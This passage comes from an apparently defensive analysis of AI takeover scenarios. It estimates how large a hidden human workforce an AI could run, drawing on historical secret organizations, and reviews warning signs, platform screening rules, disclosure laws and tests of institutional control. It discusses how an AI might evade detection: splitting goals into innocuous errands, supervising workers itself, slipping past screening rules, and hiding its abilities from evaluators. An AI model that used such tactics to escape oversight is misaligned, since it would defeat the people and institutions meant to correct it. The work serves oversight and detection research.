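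The researchers couldn't count members directly, so they built a model in which cartels gain people through recruitment and lose them through arrests, killings and dropouts. They fitted it to ten years of data on homicides, missing persons and arrests, assuming that 10% of the deaths and disappearances and 5% of the arrests involved cartel members. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects that the total depends largely on such assumed proportions. The published range allows for errors of about 20% in these proportions, but the real errors could be larger.

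A separate US estimate gives some support to the model's figure of about 47,000 members for the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels combined. The Los Angeles Times' *How many people work for the Mexican drug cartels* (2023) reported the estimate as almost 45,000 members, associates, facilitators and brokers for the two cartels. However, it covers more than 100 countries and includes people who may not count as members, and Mexico's president dismissed it. Prieto-Curiel has since raised his total to about 183,000, according to Latin Times.

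In the model, cartels recruited 19,300 people in 2021, more than enough to replace the 6,500 members who died in fights with other cartels and the 5,700 whom the authorities arrested. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that entry-level cartel jobs pay at least 50% more than Mexico's minimum wage. An illegal employer can apparently attract many recruits to deadly work without paying very high wages.

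But everyone knows the cartels exist, and the police regularly arrest their members. Cartels survive because they control territory, bribe or threaten officials and can use violence against people who talk. On the model's figures, the authorities arrest about 3% of members a year. At that rate, a hidden workforce of 1,000 would give police around 30 people a year to question. A cartel can tolerate that, but an AI that still needed to keep its existence secret probably couldn't.

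### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea sends programmers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to earn money for the government by working remotely for foreign companies under false identities. In March 2024, a United Nations panel of experts cited an estimate of about 3,000 such workers abroad and 1,000 inside North Korea, who together earned $250 million to $600 million a year. That is $62,500 to $150,000 per worker a year.

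Skilled North Korean remote workers have kept their real employer secret for years. A US indictment from December 2024 describes two North Korean companies with at least 130 of these workers, who allegedly brought in at least $88 million over about six years. They are hard to detect because the businesses that hire them may never meet them, and the work they do is often real.

North Korean remote workers also need local helpers. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping them get jobs at 309 US companies, partly by keeping their work computers in her home. Such helpers are easier to catch than the programmers because they live within reach of the police and have physical evidence in their homes.

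The program has continued even though the US government has publicly warned companies about it since 2022. Exposing an organization is therefore much easier than finding everyone who works for it. But unlike hired strangers, the programmers work for a government that trained them, sends minders with them and can punish their families at home. An AI could also do similar remote work itself, so the program is a better precedent for how an AI might earn money than for how it might control a human workforce.

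### Saboteurs recruited online

People hired for sabotage in Europe are much closer to hired strangers. Many had no intelligence training, and recruiters found them through messaging services and offered them money. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, counted three attacks linked to Russia in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, though Russia denies responsibility.

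In December 2023, a Polish court convicted 14 people over a network that had prepared sabotage for Russian intelligence. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. The organizer had made contact online with people acting for Russia's Wagner Group and found others to carry out the attack. Police arrested him within weeks, and a court later sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

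The recruits in such cases are usually replaceable and often careless. They appear on security cameras, and their phones may contain their instructions. But the people directing them can stay in Russia, beyond the reach of European police, and recruit somebody else. An AI would also be hard to arrest, although investigators could seize its money or shut down the servers it ran on.

| Organization | Size | Duration | Skill | How outsiders learned of it | What protected it |
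|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak | About three years of wartime secrecy | Mixed, with a highly skilled core | Spies, rumors, missing publications | The US government and wartime controls |
| Mexican cartels | About 175,000 in 150 groups | Decades, but not hidden | Mostly low | Arrests, killings, open violence | Territory, corruption and fear |
| North Korean remote workers | About 4,000 | At least several years | High | Identity checks, helpers' arrests, seized computers | A state that trains and controls them |
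| Saboteurs recruited online | Usually small groups | Days to months | Low | Cameras, phone records, arrests | Foreign handlers whom police can't reach |

The two largest organizations had the protection of a state or territory. No private employer in the four cases kept thousands of hired strangers secret for years without such protection. Unknown examples could exist, as Hagen's objection implies, but an estimate has to rely on the known ones.

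### Whether AI changes the limit

An AI could replace the human managers, who would otherwise know the most about a secret operation. If every manager in a human organization supervises ten people, 1,000 workers need 100 supervisors, ten senior managers and one head. If those 111 people know the secret and *p* is 409 per million, there is a 20% chance that at least one of them exposes it within five years. An AI could supervise all 1,000 workers itself, which would remove the risk that informed managers boast, quarrel or change sides.

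An AI could give every worker a believable reason for the task and remember what it had told each of them, which human organizers find difficult with more than a few people. It wouldn't have to introduce the workers to one another, so arresting one might not lead the police to any others. Nearly all the workers would then be taking part in a conspiracy without realizing it, which Dentith points out is possible.

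An AI has to give its instructions through a phone or computer, while a human boss can give them in person, so one worker's phone might hold a complete record of the work. Investigators who found the AI's accounts and servers might also uncover all the workers at once, even if the workers had never met. And if many copies of the AI manage the workers, its developer or hosting company might notice the copies even if every worker stays silent.

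Secrecy also makes skilled work harder. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians at Los Alamos solved three calculation problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. This is one man's memory, and other changes probably contributed, including a better way of organizing the calculations. Still, people who know the purpose of their work can notice a strange result and suggest a better method.

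Feynman also recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium dangerously because nobody had told them what could happen if too much of it was in one place. The project had to tell some of them more to prevent an accident. An AI with excellent sensors could catch more such mistakes itself, but it would have to anticipate what a worker might do wrong without being in the room.

Hired people can also cheat, quit or report the job. An AI could ask for photographs or pay a second person to check on the first. But hiring a checker for every task doubles the number of people and payments, and an honest checker may start to wonder what the job is for. A failed errand causes little delay, but a skilled project may lose weeks if a trained worker leaves, and each replacement is another person who might become suspicious.

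AI would probably raise the limit on the size of a hidden workforce most for short, simple errands, where workers need to know almost nothing. It would help less with skilled teams, because those workers need to understand more about the work. It would help least with factories, because clever supervision can't hide a building, its deliveries or its electricity use.

### Rough limits

The ranges below are judgments based on the cases and calculations above. They apply to an AI that has neither a friendly government nor territory of its own.

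| Hidden workforce | Plausible limit | How long it might last | Most likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands | 1,000 to 10,000 people in total | Months to two years | Outsiders connect the tasks or payments |
| Skilled teams | 10 to 100 people who understand the purpose | One to five years | Someone talks |
| Factories | 50 to 500 workers at one or a few sites | Months to two years | Neighbors, suppliers, inspectors or former workers notice |

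The range for errands applies to tasks that look legal and harmless. For arson or violence, the limit is probably dozens of people, because the police investigate each crime and can give the people they arrest a reason to cooperate. Most people running errands would work for only a few hours, so the number active at once would be far below 10,000.

A skilled team could be larger than 100 if most of its members believed they were doing ordinary research. Clymer's fictional laboratories, whose staff don't know the real purpose of their work, are plausible in this respect. The range would be too high if at least one in 100 informed strangers talked each year, because a group of just 20 would then probably expose the secret within five years.

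The estimate for factories is the least certain. The range doesn't cover a factory that openly makes a believable product. If the factory itself must stay secret, even 500 workers would need housing, transport and supplies, and at Oak Ridge's rate of turnover about 400 people would leave every year. A state's protection could raise the limit to tens of thousands or more, as it did for the Manhattan Project, but the AI would first have to win over or deceive that state.

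## Warning signs each kind of scenario would give

A hidden workforce is usually discovered because someone talks or because outsiders notice that its activities are connected. Other kinds of takeover would leave different traces, or none. The table covers only signs related to labor, and its timings are rough judgments based on the scenarios.

| Scenario | Labor-related signs | Who could see them | How early | Innocent activity that looks the same |
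|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired proxies | Many small jobs for one hidden customer, linked payments, firms with no person in charge | Task platforms, banks, police, the workers | Weeks to months before the seizure, if someone connects the jobs | Deliveries, market research, publicity stunts, shell companies |
| An open workforce that robots replace | AI production needs fewer people, and humanoid robot output climbs | Chipmakers, power companies, robot makers, statisticians | Years | Automation to save money |
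| Surrendered control | Staff can't overrule the AI or work without it | Officials, auditors, legislators | Years, but with no clear moment of alarm | Good software that staff rightly trust |
| Seizure of a state | Machines replace soldiers and officials who could refuse orders | Legislators, military auditors, soldiers | Years for the automation, hours or days for a coup | Military modernization |
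| Few or no people | One odd laboratory job, or nothing | Laboratory suppliers, if anyone | Possibly never | Routine research |

Even a sign that fits a scenario well is much more likely to have an ordinary cause, because the innocent activity in the last column happens every day and no takeover has ever happened.

### Jobs, payments and firms with no one in charge

A single job will rarely expose an AI that hires proxies. RentAHuman suggests that customers send someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event, and an AI preparing to seize power might request the same errands as a shop owner. The lawyer writing in JURIST points out that an agent can split one goal into many harmless-looking errands, so that neither the workers nor the platform's staff see enough to work out the goal.

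The platform can best notice a pattern, because it can compare accounts, wording and posting times, but it can't see jobs on other sites. Banks and card companies can follow money between sites, and the same lawyer found that RentAHuman pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so a payment should lead back to an account that somebody opened. But banks don't see the tasks, and a $25 payment for an errand looks like any other $25 payment. Someone would have to combine the platform's records with the banks', and investigators would usually need a complaint before they tried.

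Investigators may sometimes be able to trace suspicious activity only as far as a company. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a firm that gradually replaced its workers with machines, handed its decisions to computers and bought back its own shares until it had no owners. He argued that corporate law didn't prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice the change.

Company documents are a poor guide to whether a person is in charge. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna, the agent running its San Francisco shop, had job listings online within five minutes of starting work. Luna had also uploaded the articles of incorporation to verify the business. Those documents were genuine, but an applicant couldn't have learned from them who would be making the decisions.

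A more useful question is whether a person can overrule the AI and answer for what it does. The San Francisco shop passes this test. Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness* describes how an employee arrived late for about 23 shifts while Luna, the shop's AI boss, apparently lost track of its attendance policy. When researchers asked Luna to review the case, it recommended dismissal, but people at Andon Labs made the final decision.

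A firm would deserve an investigation if neither its employees nor regulators could find a human owner. Most such firms would probably have human owners who were hiding from creditors, tax authorities or publicity.

### A test of seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple rules could pick out suspicious listings on RentAHuman. They first read all 303 listings in their sample separately and labeled those that involved abuse, such as fraud or impersonation. They then wrote seven rules. Six looked for suspicious content:

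- creating accounts
- sharing login details
- paying or communicating outside the platform
- getting around security codes
- impersonation or secrecy
- following social media accounts in bulk

The seventh flagged listings that offered many places at low pay.

Together the rules flagged 52 listings, or 17.2% of the total. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 of these as abuse and one as a false positive, a harmless listing flagged by mistake. They didn't count obvious tests and spam as false positives. The rule about many low-paid places produced 35 of the flags, including the false positive.

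This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote and tested the rules on the same listings. They argue that finishing the labels first avoided circularity. That kept the rules from influencing most of the labels, but they could still have written the rules to fit the labels. They also confirmed two borderline listings as abuse only after the rules had flagged them.

Mehta and Deshkumar's six classes of abuse also add up to only 35 listings, so at least 16 of the 51 flagged listings belong to no class. If all 16 were harmless, about a third of the flags would be false alarms.

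The rules could easily do worse on another site. They suit the crude listings from RentAHuman's first two weeks, and Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a more careful customer could avoid triggering them. On a site for short surveys or image labeling, much of the legitimate work would also offer many openings at low pay.

The proportion of dangerous listings also affects what share of flags are wrong. Suppose a site has 100,000 listings, 100 of them dangerous. If the rules caught all 100 and wrongly flagged one in 252 of the rest, as in the test, they would flag about 396 harmless listings, and four out of five flags would be wrong. The test produced only one false alarm, which is too few to establish the error rate. If the true rate were 2%, which the test can't rule out, there would be about 2,000 false alarms.

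For takeover scenarios, missed cases are a bigger problem than false alarms. The screening rules target familiar kinds of fraud, so a request to collect a box of ordinary electric motors would trigger none of them. They might catch an AI that raised money through fraud, but probably not one that paid honestly for legal errands.

### Rules on identifying AI employers

Platforms and workers would have to guess less about who they are dealing with if agents had to identify themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

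In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets this duty broadly for agents. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, including when it negotiates or concludes a contract. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will meet people must design it to identify itself whenever contact is reasonably likely. An agent interviewing a job applicant would clearly have to identify itself. In San Francisco, where EU law doesn't apply, some of Luna's applicants reportedly didn't realize they were talking to an AI.

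However, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, notes that the guidelines aren't binding. The Act itself requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. The duty to name whoever is behind the agent, which would be more useful to an investigator, comes from the Commission's interpretation.

The duty also doesn't apply when a human manager properly reviews an AI's messages and sends them to the worker, so an AI with a human ally, like those in Karnofsky's essay, could stay hidden without violating it. An AI that had escaped from its developer could ignore the duty.

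American proposals are less advanced. Senator Mark Warner's (2026) *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would require companies that offer agents to act for users on large online platforms to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The agents would have to record their actions in real time. CyberScoop reports that providers would also have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. Warner released the bill as a discussion draft before his office announced on 21 July that he was introducing it (Sen. Warner's office, 2026).

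The bill mainly concerns shopping, social media and account settings, and an agent's records would go to its user, not to people the agent hired. It also applies only to platforms with more than 50 million US customers. RentAHuman is almost certainly far too small, but a very large jobs site might qualify.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes liability instead of identification. Holding users, workers and AI developers responsible for crimes that agents arrange would give owners a good reason to supervise their agents' hiring. But one of the paper's scenarios involves an anonymous user, and a court can't punish an owner nobody can find, so liability works much better alongside some form of identification.

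All of these measures work best on honest employers. In *Know Your Agent*, a consultancy briefing, Loosemore (2026) warns that some agents will act through a customer's ordinary browser and may be impossible to tell apart from the customer. He recommends checking the credentials of agents that declare themselves and limiting what any account can do, by capping spending and asking the person for approval again before important actions.

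A task platform could limit how many people an account can hire before its owner proves their identity. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that a person approve listings with unusually many places or high pay, and that labels show workers whether a listing was posted through software. Such limits would inconvenience some legitimate customers, but they don't depend on an AI admitting that it is one.

### How many people AI production still needs

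When robots are replacing a workforce that operates openly, the uncertainty is about how close AI is to managing without people. Two of the signs Cotra and Lee would watch are the number of people AI production still needs and the output of humanoid robots.

Cotra would track the headcount over time, which could give a long warning. If the number is 20 million now, it would have to halve about 14 times to fall to roughly 1,200. That would take 14 years if it halved every year, or seven if it halved every six months. A yearly survey would show the decline well before then.

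The survey would have to count the workers the industry couldn't run without, rather than everyone it employs. If the industry grew from 20 million workers to 25 million while the number it couldn't run without fell from five million to 500,000, total employment would look reassuring even though AI had become far less dependent on people. The survey would also have to include contractors. If a chipmaker moved 5,000 repair workers to a contractor, the drop in its staff would look like automation even though the same people were still doing the work.

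Existing statistics don't measure how much AI depends on human workers, which is Cotra's question. According to the National Law Review (2026), New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make certain businesses report each year on how AI affects their hiring, though the governor had apparently not signed it by 25 June. California has announced a public tracker of AI-related job losses based on unemployment insurance claims. Both concern AI's effect on jobs. Unemployment claims would not include a repair crew that no machine can replace, which is the kind of labor Cotra wants to count.

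Lee would instead watch humanoid robots, which he calls "a canary in the coal mine". Production figures alone could cause a false alarm, because a company might build 100,000 humanoids for demonstrations, research or entertainment. The number that had worked a full month in a factory without human help would be more informative, though manufacturers might not want to publish it.

### Why Cotra and Lee read specialized robots differently

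Lee watches for humanoid robots because he expects specialized machines to leave a few tasks for people. A robot arm bolted to the floor still needs someone to bring it parts and fix it when it breaks, so in his view each additional arm creates more work for people. Only a machine that can do miscellaneous jobs could replace them. Lee would therefore be reassured if factories automated quickly but bought hardly any humanoids.

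Cotra would see the same factories as progress toward self-sufficient AI, because machines would be doing more of the work. She expects general-purpose robot software to take over the harder tasks. She compares this with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. If she is right, machines could take over the last few percent of the work quite suddenly, even if specialized robots had done most of the automating over the preceding years. She accepts that this last step might need humanoids or something more exotic.

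Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the tasks still left to humans are simply the next to be automated or a different kind of problem. To find out, researchers would have to revisit the same factories every year. A shrinking list of human tasks would support Cotra's view, while finding that the same tasks remained as output grew would support Lee's.

Companies will buy robots that save them money whether the AI running the robots is loyal or misaligned, so the headcount and robot output would look the same in both cases. These figures are most useful for estimating how much time is left to find out by other means whether the AI is safe.

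### Whether institutions can still reverse a decision

In scenarios of surrendered control, employment figures may not change, because people keep their jobs while the AI makes the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki name three things people may still have after delegating: the right to decide, other systems or staff to fall back on, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An institution could test whether it really has each of these.

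In an imaginary benefits office, an AI recommends decisions on 10,000 claims a week and officials overturn 20. The AI may be very good, or the officials may have stopped reading the claims. Supervisors could find out by inserting 100 recommendations they know are wrong. If officials caught 90 of them, they would have real authority over the decisions, but if they caught only five, they would have little authority in practice.

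The office could also turn the AI off for a week. If 1,000 of the claims were urgent and the staff could process 1,500 by hand, the office could manage in an emergency, though with a large backlog. If they could process only 500, some people would go without money they needed urgently, and a minister would hesitate to switch the AI off for long. Repeating the test each year would show the staff losing the ability to do the work by hand. If a fifth of the experienced staff left every year and weren't replaced, only about a third would remain after five years.

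The third ability belongs to the legislature or ministry above the office. It would need the legal power to end the arrangement, but also enough money, and enough people who understand the system, to set up another one.

Failing such a test isn't always alarming. An office that can't return to paper forms may have sensibly stopped paying for skills it rarely needs. Losing the ability to work without AI matters most in courts, armies, power companies and other institutions that people would need to take back control.

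A successful test can also mislead. One office might cope without AI for a week because the banks and ministries it deals with still have theirs. If they all rely on the same model, they could lose it at the same time. Testing several institutions together would be more realistic, but it could do real harm.

The main warning sign for the seizure of a state would be a fall in the number of people who must cooperate for an order to take effect. Legislators could see this years ahead in budgets for autonomous weapons and in plans to cut staff, unless those budgets were secret. But there is a strong innocent explanation, since armies also buy these weapons to keep soldiers out of danger. Once a coup had begun, there might be only a few hours of warning left.

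### What to watch when an AI needs almost nobody

Warning signs based on human labor are least useful for scenarios like Yudkowsky's, in which the AI needs only one recruit and a routine order. The supplier's staff would see only ordinary work, and there would be no hiring campaign or unusual payroll.

Robot statistics wouldn't help either, because self-replicating biological machines could make AI self-sufficient without humanoids. If such machines arrived much sooner than Lee expects, the world could be in much more danger than people would infer from seeing only a few thousand clumsy humanoids.

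Observers would have to monitor what AI models can do and what they have access to. The relevant capabilities include planning a series of experiments, learning a lot from each result, and designing something new that works when a laboratory builds it. Evaluators can test for these before an AI hires anyone, but they might miss an AI that hides its abilities, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

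Automated laboratories matter because they could make even the one recruit unnecessary. It would help to know how many laboratories let software start an experiment without a person's approval, which AI systems can use them, and whether anyone reads the records. Suppliers could also notice unusual orders. None of this would prove a plot, because a drug company might have good reasons for using both very capable AI and a highly automated laboratory. But a strong model connected to such a laboratory deserves closer attention than either alone.

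### When seeing no hiring is reassuring

The lack of visible large-scale hiring by AI systems is a reason to think a takeover is distant only under three conditions. The AI must need new workers, outsiders must be able to notice it hiring them, and they must notice in time.

Each of these conditions can fail. An AI might need almost no human labor, or it might depend on people who already have jobs, such as power station staff and officials who follow its advice. It might also hire through a respectable company whose applicants and customers see nothing unusual.

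The absence of hiring is weaker evidence against a takeover if some takeovers don't require hiring or observers often miss it. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is preparing a takeover. If every takeover required hiring and observers noticed it 95% of the time, seeing none would lower that estimate to about 0.6%. If only half of takeovers required hiring and observers noticed it 60% of the time, they would see no hiring in 70% of takeover attempts, and the estimate would fall only to about 7%. Both calculations assume no false alarms.

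A lack of warning signs is strongest as evidence against scenarios that need a huge open workforce. Millions of people couldn't move to special economic zones to build robots without anyone noticing, so if nobody has noticed such a move, it hasn't happened. A lack of warning signs is also fairly strong evidence against scenarios in which an AI needs a secret factory but has neither robots nor influence over a government.

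Even then, hiring may come too late to be a useful warning. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes before the zones hire anyone, so someone who waited for mass hiring before worrying would miss the best chance to stop the takeover.
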